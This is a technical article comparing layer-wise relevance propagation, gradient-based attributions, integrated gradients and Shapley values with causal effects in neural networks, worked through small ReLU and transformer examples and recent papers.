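The Hessian of a large network takes a long time to compute, but the formula uses only the curvature along the main directions in which the inputs vary. Comparing f(μ) with the outputs a tiny step to either side of μ along each direction gives that curvature. This method reduced the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network with four hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, with almost the same result.

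The expansion assumes smooth activation functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The correction disappears, and the estimate is the output for the average input. In the example, this gives the right answer for do(x₁ = 2), since f(2, 0.5) = 1. For do(x₂ = 0.9) it gives f(1, 0.9) = 1.8, although the true average is 1.35. The estimate is too high because h₂ is on for the average input but off for half of the actual inputs. The procedure can therefore give wrong estimates for ReLU networks, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a ReLU network in their first experiment.

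### The assumption about the inputs

The first two steps assume that the inputs do not cause one another, though they may be correlated through hidden common causes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues give the example of neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar colours, but someone can paint over one without changing the next. Under this assumption, setting xᵢ leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, so the training data supply their means and covariances.

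Within the network SCM, the assumption holds whenever the inputs come from outside, because overwriting one entered value doesn't change the others. The assumption matters when someone interprets the average as the effect of changing the real feature. In a case study, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, found that ignoring dependence among inputs increased the number of reported causes, 14.9% of which were spurious under their causal model.

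The assumption also fails inside a recurrent network that uses its outputs as later inputs, because setting one value changes the inputs that follow. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore rerun the network on every training sequence with the altered value and estimate the means and covariances from the results.

### The experiments

The most informative experiment uses artificial sequences in which only the first three values depend on the class. These values cluster around 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining values are noise around zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a recurrent network with one hidden neuron to 98.94% accuracy. They compared their method's attributions with those of integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. They then replaced each of the three values with noise in a million test sequences and counted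 how many predictions changed.

| Position | Causal attribution | Integrated gradients | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1,956 |
| Second | 0.72 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Third | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The network had learned to ignore the third value. Causal attribution gives it a score of zero, while integrated gradients gives it a positive score. However, the comparison shows only positive scores, so the zero could also stand for a negative one. The order of the first two values is less clear. Causal attribution ranks the second higher, although replacing the first changed over 200 times as many predictions. Replacing the second raised the average test error slightly more, to 0.01072, compared with 0.01068 for the first.

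Another experiment used measurements of iris flowers. In the regressors, small petals had a positive effect on the score for *Iris setosa*, medium ones on *versicolor* and large ones on *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data similarly split the species by petal width. This is more a sanity check than a test, since a purely correlational method would also find the pattern.

On NASA flight data, the network predicted each step of a trajectory and used the prediction as its next input. In one abnormal landing on a slippery runway, the attributions for lateral acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown pointed to acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier. This structure agreed with the flight recorder report and did not appear in a normal flight, though the comparison covers only two flights.

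In the last experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a generative network that draws digits from ten variables for the digit's class and ten for its style, then measured the effect of each variable on every pixel. They could compute the expectations directly, without the Taylor expansion, because they knew the distribution of the variables. One style variable controlled rotation and another controlled size, while the other eight had no discernible effect. Visual inspection of the images drawn after each intervention confirmed these results.

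### Averages and single inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also use their attributions to explain single predictions, evaluating each regressor at the input's actual value. In the two-unit network, x₁ = 2 then receives an attribution of 0.25 whether x₂ is 0 or 1. Yet setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1 at (2, 1) and has no effect at (2, 0). The average contrast of 0.5 is also wrong for both inputs.

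Averaging can also hide an effect completely. The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) outputs 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match, so changing either input always changes the output by 1. But if all four input combinations are equally common, switching an input from 0 to 1 raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half, so every causal attribution is zero.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues see the averaging as an advantage. For the function f(a, b) = ab with the baseline (2, 2), they note that integrated gradients assigns about 3.5 to a for the input (3, 5) and about 51 for (3, 100). They call this misleading because a and its baseline are the same in both cases. But lowering a from 3 to 2 reduces the product by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second. A score for a single input should reflect that difference, so their objection applies only if someone reads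 the score as a measure of a's general influence, where there is reason to average the difference out.

### Concepts instead of neurons

A year earlier, in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg noted that a network's structure and weights form a causal model. They considered that model technically correct but a poor explanation, because few people learn anything from hearing that a particular neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian. They also objected that LRP redistributes activation to pixels without defining the intervention its scores correspond to.

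Harradon and colleagues built a model of concepts. At several depths in an image classifier, an autoencoder compresses the activity into a set of feature maps and reconstructs it from them. Its training favours smooth, sparse maps and reconstructions that preserve the classifier's output. They intervened by setting whole maps to zero, because overwriting neurons could create combinations of activations that no input would produce. They zeroed maps at random across many images, reduced each map to a high or low value, and fitted a causal Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

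Their causal quantity compares an intervention with no intervention at all. The effect of setting a concept to c is

P(outcome | do(concept = c), evidence) − P(outcome | evidence),

where the evidence leaves out the concept itself and everything downstream of it. The expected causal effect averages this over the values of c that are plausible for the case. Applied to the input (2, 1) in the two-unit network, x₁ has an effect of 0.5, because the output is certain to be 2 if x₁ is set to 2 and has a probability of one half if x₁ varies. The effect of x₂ is also 0.5. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output twice as much as setting x₁ to 0, but a probability of one particular output does not register the difference.

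In a pedestrian detector, a concept that seemed to represent a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, and one for feet had 0.0007. These are effects in the fitted Bayesian network, so they describe the classifier only to the extent that the fit is good. People named the concepts by looking at images with similar maps.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) moves the causal analysis into training, with an objective that shapes how much each concept affects the output, so that the concepts a network activates are the ones that cause its decision. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, simplify an existing network by merging neighbouring layers into one causal node if their activations are similar enough. That criterion measures association, so if a layer only rotates its input, the linear version of their measure gives a perfect similarity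 of 1, even though removing the layer could change the output.

### Direct and indirect effects

In an ordinary network, no input neuron's equation depends on another input, so every effect of an input is direct. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) adds dependencies between inputs. In the paper's example, socioeconomic status affects education and job role, which affect income. A fair predictor of income might be allowed to depend on status through education and job role, but not directly.

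Three averages measure the effect of changing xᵢ from a reference value to a new one. For the total effect, the inputs that xᵢ causes respond to the change. For the direct effect, xᵢ changes but those inputs keep the values they would have under the reference value. For the indirect effect, xᵢ stays at the reference value and those inputs take the values they would have had after the change.

Suppose the two-unit network had a link x₂ = x₁/2. Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 would change the input from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and the output from 0 to 2, so the total effect is 2. The direct effect is 0, because the output at (2, 0) is still 0. The indirect effect is 1, because the output at (0, 1) is 1. Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but here that sum is only 1. The remaining 1 appears only when both inputs change together, so their description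 holds for linear functions but not for networks in general.

Their method trains the links along with the network. Each training round first updates the ordinary layers alone. It then computes the dependent features from their causes, updates everything, and penalises computed values that differ from the data. The table gives the average error in the estimated total effects:

| Data | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues |
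|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Car fuel consumption | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Lung cancer | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Protein signalling | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The lung cancer result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. For fuel consumption, Reddy and colleagues drew the causal graph themselves and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5, so the "true" effects depend on that graph.

The errors measure distance from effects in the feature SCM, so they do not show that the older method misdescribes the network. Adding links changes the question from what the network does with an altered input to what would happen if the feature itself were altered.

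### Intrinsic contributions

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different quantity, the intrinsic contribution. Suppose train A delays train B, which delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution concerns how late C would have been if B had passed on the delay from A without adding any of its own, rather than how late C would have been if B had been on time.

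In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its causes and an independent noise term, which isolates what the variable itself adds. A standard intervention do(xⱼ = a) discards the equation for xⱼ. A structure-preserving intervention keeps the equation and the actual values of the causes, but draws a new value for the noise. Repeating this with random draws leaves the overall distribution of the variables unchanged.

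Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the idea to a network's inputs. Let Uⱼ be the noise term of feature xⱼ, and let U_T be a set of noise terms that are already known. The intrinsic contribution of xⱼ is then

[ Var(E[y | U_T, Uⱼ]) − Var(E[y | U_T]) ] / Var(y),

which is the additional share of the output's variance that Uⱼ explains. Since the answer depends on T, they average over every order in which the noise terms could become known, as the Shapley value does. Alternatively, they use only orders in which causes come before their effects.

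With independent inputs, the contributions combine Sobol' indices, a standard tool for dividing a function's variance among its inputs. In the two-unit network, the output has variance 11/16. Of this, x₁ alone accounts for 1/16, x₂ alone for 9/16 and their interaction for 1/16. Splitting the interaction equally gives x₁ about 14% of the variance and x₂ about 86%.

With the link x₂ = x₁/2, however, x₁ fully determines x₂, so the intrinsic contribution of x₂ is 0 and x₁ receives 100%. The network itself is unchanged, and overwriting x₂ with 0 at the input (2, 1) still lowers the output from 2 to 0. A feature can therefore have an intrinsic contribution of zero even when the network's output depends on it.

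The equations of the feature SCM are usually unknown, and Janzing and colleagues warn that different equations can fit the same graph and data but yield different contributions. Saha and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that there are no hidden common causes and that the equations are smooth and invertible. They prove that any two models that meet these assumptions and match the data give the same contributions. They fit such a model with a causal normalizing flow, an invertible network that generates the features from independent noise. The version restricted to causal orders needs only the graph and observational data.

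They tested the contributions by keeping the highest-ranked features, setting the others to zero and measuring how much the output changed, with a smaller change being better. On synthetic data, their method tied with all but one of its competitors at 1.9. It scored 2.52 on fuel consumption data, against 2.72 for the best alternative, and 5.17 on criminal records, against 5.48. However, setting features to zero is an ordinary intervention on the network. The test can show that a ranking is useful for predicting such interventions, but not that it correctly separates what a feature adds from what it inherits.

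## Which causal effect, if any, does a relevance score equal?

In a ReLU network, a feature's score under rule 0 equals the effect of setting that feature to zero while keeping every hidden unit on or off as it was for the actual input. This intervention is unusual because some units would normally switch on or off when the feature changes. Scores from other LRP rules equal effects in models that differ further from the network.

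### Rule 0 and the gradient

The derivation starts from a known identity. In a ReLU network, rule 0 gives each feature its value times the partial derivative of the output with respect to it:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

This product is an attribution method in its own right, known as gradient times input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove the identity one layer at a time. Let zₖ be the weighted sum that unit k computes, including its bias, and let dₖ be the derivative of the output with respect to zₖ. Suppose that every unit k in some layer has relevance zₖdₖ. This is true of the output unit, whose relevance is its own value and whose derivative is 1. Rule 0 then gives a unit j in the layer below

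Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · zₖdₖ = aⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖdₖ.

The sums zₖ cancel, and by the chain rule the relevance of unit j is aⱼ times the derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ. An active unit's activation equals its weighted sum, and an inactive unit's relevance is zero, so the next step down starts from the same form, value times derivative. Repeating the step down to the inputs proves the identity.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues derive the identity from a more general result and credit two papers from 2016 with earlier proofs. Gibaru and Nyiri extend it to networks with max-pooling. They exclude linear hidden units whose contributions cancel to exactly zero, because rule 0 would divide by zero there.

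*A General Taylor Framework* also states that relevance scores under the ε rule equal gradient times input, which is accurate when ε is negligible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a fairly large ε of 0.1 on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos, so its scores only resemble gradient times input.

The derivative itself has a useful form. Ancona and colleagues write it as a sum over all paths from the feature to the output:

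∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths of (product of the weights) · (product of the gates).

The gate of a ReLU unit is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so a path contributes only if all its ReLU units are on.

In the two-unit network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both units are on at the input (2, 1). The paths from x₁ have weight products of 1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, which sum to 0. The paths from x₂ have weight products of 1 through h₁ and (−1)(−1) = 1 through h₂, which sum to 2. Multiplying each sum by its feature's value gives the rule-0 scores, 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

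Multiplying the derivative by the feature's value measures how much of the output depends on the feature's presence, rather than how sensitive the output is to the feature. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment. But if someone has put 1,000 dollars into the first and 50 into the second, withdrawing the first would reduce the capital by 1,050 dollars and withdrawing the second by only 500.

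### From the gradient to an intervention

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but setting a feature to zero may be a large one. Holding the gates fixed makes the network linear, so the derivative then applies to changes of any size. The causal argument that follows is an inference from the path formula, not a theorem from these papers.

Write each ReLU unit as a product, ReLU(z) = g · z, where g is its gate. Run the network on the input x, record every gate, and hold it at the recorded value. The network then becomes the frozen-gate model

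fₓ(x′) = Σᵢ Wᵢx′ᵢ + B,

where Wᵢ is the sum over active paths from feature i and B collects what the biases contribute along their own active paths. The subscript x is a reminder that a different input may produce a different model. The frozen-gate model gives the same output as the network at x and at any other input with the same gates.

Now apply do(xᵢ = 0) to this model. The output falls by

fₓ(x) − fₓ(x with xᵢ = 0) = Wᵢxᵢ = Rᵢ.

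The rule-0 score therefore equals the unit-level effect of removing the feature in the frozen-gate model, measured as the fall in the output. With both gates on, the two-unit network becomes y = 2x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output at 2, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 0, so the effects are 0 and 2, matching the rule-0 scores.

This is the calculation used in path analysis, the classical method for linear causal models. In a linear SCM, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a background term. Multiplying the coefficients along each directed path from one variable to another, then adding up the products, gives the total effect per unit change in the first variable. The frozen-gate model is a linear SCM whose coefficients are the network's weights, with the connections into inactive units removed. Wᵢ is therefore the total effect per unit change in feature i.

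Linearity also means that setting xᵢ to a instead of 0 lowers the output by (xᵢ − a)Wᵢ, and that setting several features to zero lowers it by the sum of their scores. Setting all features to zero leaves B, so the scores and the bias terms add up to the output. Gibaru and Nyiri found that biases receive on average 92% of the output of VGG-16 under rule 0, so with the gates frozen, setting every input value to zero would remove only about 8% of the output on average.

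The same argument applies to hidden units. The score of h₂ is −1, and setting h₂ to 0 raises the output from 2 to 3. There is no gate between the last hidden layer and a linear output, so the frozen-gate model and the network respond identically to interventions on units in that layer, and the rule-0 scores of those units are exact effects in the network SCM.

### Gates as mediators

The frozen-gate model can also be described as an intervention on the network itself. Add each gate to the network SCM as a separate variable, with the equation g = 1 if z > 0 and g = 0 otherwise. A feature then influences the output in two ways: through the signals that pass along the connections, and through the gates that decide which signals pass. The gates are mediators, variables through which a cause acts. A direct effect is what remains of an effect when the mediators cannot respond:

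Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x) under do(xᵢ = 0, every gate = its actual value).

Gibaru and Nyiri describe the derivative of the output with respect to a unit in similar terms. They treat the unit's value as a free variable and recompute everything downstream, keeping each operation on the same branch. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, measured direct effects in which the mediators were other input features.

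The total effect includes the response of the gates. When x₁ falls from 2 to 0 in the two-unit network, h₂ switches off as x₁ passes 1, and the output ends at 1. The total effect is therefore 1, although the direct effect is 0. Holding the gate of h₂ on would give it the value −1, which a ReLU unit never outputs. This intervention is possible in software, but no input would put the network in that state.

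Ancona and colleagues express the total effect as the feature's value times its derivative, averaged as that feature alone moves from zero to its actual value. For x₁, the derivative is 1 below the switch and 0 above it. The average is ½ and x₁ is 2, so the total effect is 2 × ½ = 1. The rule-0 score uses only the derivative at the feature's actual value, so it equals the total effect whenever no gate switches between zero and that value.

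The beach network, f = 0.8 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), meets this condition at the input (1, 1), because lowering one feature alone leaves the gate on until that feature reaches 0. The rule-0 score of 0.8 for each feature therefore equals the total effect of removing that feature. Rule 0 can match both effects and still conserve relevance because it gives the bias a score of −0.8.

### Smooth activations

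For activation functions other than ReLU, rule 0 no longer equals gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues show that it replaces the derivative of each activation function φ with the ratio φ(z)/z. The scores still have a causal interpretation, because any activation can be written as φ(z) = [φ(z)/z] · z for z ≠ 0. Holding the factor in brackets fixed gives a linear model in which the effect of removing a feature is exactly its rule 0 score.

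How closely the frozen model resembles the network depends on the activation function. For the hyperbolic tangent, which is zero at zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25. The unit is therefore about 200 times more sensitive in the frozen model than in the network. Ancona and colleagues found that in networks with sigmoid or softplus units, the scores concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful. In these cases the score still equals a causal effect in the frozen model, but that model differs too much from the network for the effect to be informative.

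### Attention and normalization

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each word or word fragment, called a token, as a list of numbers. Its attention heads combine information from different tokens by taking weighted averages, with weights that also depend on the tokens. Normalization layers divide each list by its standard deviation. Both operations multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the input, much as a gate does.

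In 2022, Ali and others proposed treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during relevance propagation. Arras and colleagues prove that LRP with these rules equals gradient times input on a modified network. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists the same constants for the main parts of a transformer.

| Part | Held at its actual value | Free to change |
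|---|---|---|
| Attention head | attention weights | the signals they average |
| Normalization layer | standard deviation | the inputs, after subtracting their mean |
| Smooth activation (GELU or SiLU) | the factor multiplying the unit's sum | the sum |

In practice, a programmer sets the software that computes derivatives to treat these factors as constants. This changes only the backward pass, so the forward pass returns the same values.

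By the same argument as for gates, a token's score is the direct effect of setting its representation to zero while these factors keep their actual values. Suppose an attention head averages two tokens, represented by the single numbers 4 and 2, with weights of ¾ and ¼. The output is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the two terms are the scores. If the weights are allowed to change, the effect depends on how they are computed. Suppose each weight is proportional to 3 raised to half the token's value, which gives a ratio of 9:3 here. Setting the first token to 0 makes the ratio 1:3, and the output falls by 2 instead of 3. Setting only the second to 0 makes the ratio 9:1, and the output rises to 3.6, although that token's score is positive. A token can therefore add to the output directly but lower it overall by taking attention away from another token.

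Freezing a ReLU gate gives the same score as taking an ordinary derivative, because the gate does not respond to a sufficiently small change. Attention weights and standard deviations respond to every change, so freezing them gives a different score. The ordinary gradient includes the immediate response of these mediators, which the rules in the table leave out.

The difference can be large in normalization layers. Doubling every input to such a layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so the products of gradient and input sum to nearly zero. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), citing Ali and others, reports that expanding the layer at the actual input leaves more than 99% of the relevance in a bias term under typical settings. Holding the standard deviation fixed returns this relevance to the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion around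 zero.

### Products and the half-rule

Achtibat and colleagues also want to explain the computations that produce attention weights, so they do not treat the weights as constants. They use the half-rule, which divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Gradient times input would assign the whole product to each factor, so the two relevances would add up to twice the product. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also use the half-rule for units that multiply two signals.

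When two factors are multiplied, as in the beach network, the half-rule gives each factor a score equal to half the effect of setting that factor to zero while the other keeps its actual value. Achtibat and colleagues prove that splitting a product equally among any number of factors gives each factor its Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

The proof covers a single product, and applying the half-rule through a chain of products may not give the Shapley values of the whole function. For y = x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of ½. If a network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₁, the half-rule gives x₁ a score of ½ + ¼ = ¾ and x₂ a score of ¼. Each feature gets ½ in a network that squares x₁ first and then multiplies by x₂. The two networks respond identically to every intervention on their inputs, but only the second network's scores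 equal the Shapley values.

Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax that produces attention weights with its linear approximation at the actual input and assign the approximation error to a bias term. Their scores can therefore still be read as effects in a linear model, but the attention weights in that model are no longer fixed.

### Rules that alter the weights

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes LRP as the chain rule with each local derivative modified. Rule 0 only freezes factors and leaves every weight at its trained value. The γ, z⁺ and αβ rules also change how strongly one unit acts on the next.

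Arras and colleagues make this explicit for the z⁺ rule. They replace each unit's sum z with z⁺, the sum of its positive contributions, multiplied by the ratio z/z⁺, which they hold constant. At the input (2, 1), the two-unit network outputs h₁ − h₂ = 3 − 1 = 2. Here z⁺ = h₁ = 3 and the ratio is ⅔, so the replacement is y = ⅔h₁ = ⅔(x₁ + x₂), which also equals 2. Removing x₁ lowers y by 4/3 and removing x₂ lowers it by ⅔, and these amounts equal the z⁺ scores. But y does not depend on h₂, although the network's output does.

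The same construction works for the other rules. Each linear model in the table returns 2 at the input (2, 1), and each rule's score for a feature is the effect of setting that feature to zero in that rule's model.

| Rule | Linear model at (2, 1) | Effect of x₁ = 0 | Effect of x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| γ = 1 | (8x₁ + 14x₂)/15 | 16/15 | 14/15 |
| z⁺ | ⅔(x₁ + x₂) | 4/3 | ⅔ |
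| α = 2, β = 1, normalised | −⅔x₁ + (10/3)x₂ | −4/3 | 10/3 |

The model for rule 0 also matches the network at every nearby input, while the others generally match it only at the input itself. At (3, 1), both hidden units are still on and the network still computes 2x₂, but the z⁺ model has become ½(x₁ + x₂) because the ratio has fallen from ⅔ to ½. Gibaru and Nyiri observe more generally that the coefficients under rule 0 stay constant as long as the pattern of gates does, while those under the other rules change with the input.

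For a direct effect to be informative about the network, the mediators held fixed have to be quantities that play a part in its computation. A transformer's attention weights and standard deviations meet this condition, as does whether a ReLU unit is on or off. The ratio z/z⁺ in the z⁺ rule does not, because it compares a unit's sum with the same sum without its negative contributions, which the network never computes. Treating this ratio as a mediator held at its actual value would make the z⁺ score a direct effect too, but the same reasoning would justify almost any score. For example, one could write the output as y = x₁ · (y/x₁), hold the second factor fixed and give all the relevance to x₁.

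The altered rules can still be useful. They can produce clearer heatmaps, and a model with the wrong response to small changes might still predict the network's response to a large one. But their scores are effects of interventions in a different SCM from the network's, so only experiments can provide evidence that the scores describe the network.

### Implicit baselines

Rule 0 compares every feature with zero, even though the user never chooses a baseline. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) accordingly classifies gradient times input as a first-order Taylor attribution with a baseline of zero. A feature whose value is zero always receives a score of zero, however strongly the output depends on it. If zero means a black pixel, black regions receive a score of zero even when the network uses them. If the data are rescaled so that zero is the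 average, the score compares each feature with its average.

Since the frozen-gate model is linear, changing the baseline to a only requires replacing xᵢ with xᵢ − a. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply this idea to activation patching, which overwrites an internal activation with its value from another input. They multiply the difference between the two activations by the coefficient from LRP.

DeepLIFT, another attribution method, also builds the baseline into the gates. According to Ancona and colleagues, it replaces each derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its sum between the baseline and the actual input. In the beach network with a baseline of (0, 0), the sum rises from −1 to 1 and the unit's output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and each feature receives 0.4. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline is the same as rule 0 if the network has no biases and its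 activation functions are zero at zero.

In deep Taylor decomposition, the baseline is the root point, and each term of the expansion is the effect of moving one feature to its root value in the linear model tangent to the network at the root. For the two-unit network at (2, 1), the nearest root, (2, 0), gave the same scores as rule 0, but the zero for x₁ has a different meaning. Under rule 0, it means that removing x₁ would change nothing with the gates frozen. In the Taylor expansion, x₁ scores zero because it has the same value at the root as at the input, and this would be true even if the output depended heavily on x₁.

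When every unit has its own root point, the scores may not correspond to any single intervention on the input. Under the z⁺ rule, the root is (0, 0) for h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and (1, 1) for h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so x₁ is compared with 0 for the first unit and with 1 for the second. If both units carry relevance, the total score for x₁ mixes these comparisons, and a single intervention can't set x₁ to both 0 and 1.

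### The causal reading of integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses an explicit baseline and does not hold any gates fixed. In an appendix, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give it a causal interpretation. For an input x and a baseline b, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b)] dα.

The derivative at each point is the limit of [f(point with xᵢ raised by δ) − f(point)]/δ as δ shrinks to zero. The numerator is the effect of an intervention that raises xᵢ by δ and leaves the other features unchanged. Geiger and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the average of these limiting effects per unit change along the straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the difference between the feature's baseline and input values.

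All these small interventions take place in the unmodified network, but most start from inputs where every feature is part of the way to its baseline, rather than from the input being explained. When the baseline is zero, Rule 0, integrated gradients and the total effect of removal can all be written as the feature's value times a derivative, but they evaluate that derivative at different points.

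| Quantity for x₁ | Where the derivative is taken | Two-unit network at (2, 1) | Beach network at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 0 | at the actual input | 0 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | along the line on which all features grow from zero | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total effect of removal | along the line on which only x₁ grows from zero | 1 | 0.8 |

Rule 0 and integrated gradients agree on the first network because it has no biases. Without biases, shrinking the whole input shrinks every unit's sum by the same proportion, so no gate switches before the input reaches zero, and the derivative is constant along the line. Rule 0 therefore equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline in any ReLU network without biases, so its scores have a second causal interpretation that doesn't require freezing the gates. In the beach network, the bias keeps the unit off for the first half of the line, so the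 average derivative is half of its value at the input.

Geiger and colleagues contrast attribution with probing, which tests whether information can be read from a unit's activity. They build a network in which one unit perfectly encodes the sum of two inputs but has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can read the sum from this unit, even though the unit has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients and rule 0 both give the unit a score of zero.

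In another of their examples, a network adds four numbers, 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit computes 3 + 4 = 7, another computes 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is their sum, 14. Integrated gradients gives both hidden units a score of 7, and so does rule 0, because the network is linear. The scores correctly measure how much each unit contributes, but they don't show that the units combine different inputs. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a limit on what a single number can represent, not as a flaw in integrated gradients.

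Some of the missing structure is available before LRP adds up its paths, since the active paths through the first unit carry 3 and 4 and those through the second carry 5 and 2. Geiger and colleagues instead test the structure by experiment, using a form of activation patching they call an interchange intervention. They propose a simpler causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether swapping in activity from another input changes the network's output as the model predicts. If the other input is 1, 1, 8 and 8, the model predicts patching the first unit will lower the output to 1 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 9 and patching the second will raise it to 3 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 23. The network produces both results, although the two units had the same score.

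## Where do relevance scores and causal effects disagree?

The two-unit network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), outputs 2 for the input (2, 1). Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output to 1, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 0. The unit-level effects of removing x₁ and x₂ are therefore 1 and 2. None of the attribution methods below gives both of these values.

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
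| Effect of setting the feature to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rule 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value from zero | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| z⁺ | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

For non-negative inputs, this network computes x₂ + min(x₁, x₂). The min term equals 1 here and becomes zero when either feature is set to zero, so both removal effects include it. The two effects therefore sum to 3, although removing both features lowers the output by only 2.

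Scores that sum to 2 can count the shared term, min(x₁, x₂), only once. The Shapley value splits it equally by averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added. If x₁ is added first, it contributes nothing and x₂ then contributes 2, but if x₂ is added first, each feature contributes 1. Integrated gradients gives the whole term to x₂, because min(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The z⁺ rule gives x₂ less than the 1 that x₂ contributes by itself.

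The Shapley values equal the average contrasts of 0.5 and 1.5 from the earlier example, where the four inputs were equally likely. With two features, both calculations average a feature's effect when the other feature is present and its effect when the other is absent. The results would differ if some of the four inputs were more common than others.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other on real tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and others compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

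### Effect without relevance

Under rule 0, x₁ has a score of 0 but a removal effect of 1. Lowering x₁ in steps, with x₂ held at 1, shows where the effect comes from.

| x₁ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As x₁ decreases, both hidden units at first fall by the same amount and the output stays at 2. When x₁ drops below 1, the gate of h₂ closes. After that, only h₁ falls, and the output falls with it. Rule 0 holds the gate open, so its scores don't reflect this change.

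Chattopadhyay and colleagues also treat a gradient as a limiting case of an individual causal effect, and they warn that looking only at such effects can hide a feature's importance when features interact. Here, rule 0 correctly describes the effect of small changes in x₁ but not the effect of removing it.

The z⁺ score of 4/3 for x₁ is closer to the true effect, but only by coincidence. At the input (10, 1), the removal effects are still 1 and 2, while z⁺ gives x₁ about 1.82 and x₂ about 0.18. The rule divides the relevance of h₁ according to the size of the features, regardless of when h₂ switches off.

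### Relevance without effect

The opposite error occurs in another network with two hidden units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

For non-negative inputs, x₂ cancels and the output is x₁, so changing x₂ to any other non-negative value has no effect. At (1, 1), the hidden units are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 1. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution of h₂, gives h₁ all the relevance and divides it equally between x₁ and x₂. Half of the relevance therefore goes to x₂, even though it has no effect on the output. At (1, 9), x₂ receives 90% of the relevance.

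Rule 0 gives the correct scores, 1 and 0, because it subtracts the relevance that reaches x₂ through h₂. The normalised αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also gives 1 and 0 at (1, 1), but it gives x₂ a score of 1/3 at (1, 2), so a check at (1, 1) alone would miss the error.

### Equal functions with different scores

The simpler network ReLU(x₁) has the same output for non-negative inputs, and there z⁺ gives x₁ all the relevance. The two networks do differ for some negative inputs, but a third one removes this complication:

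y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

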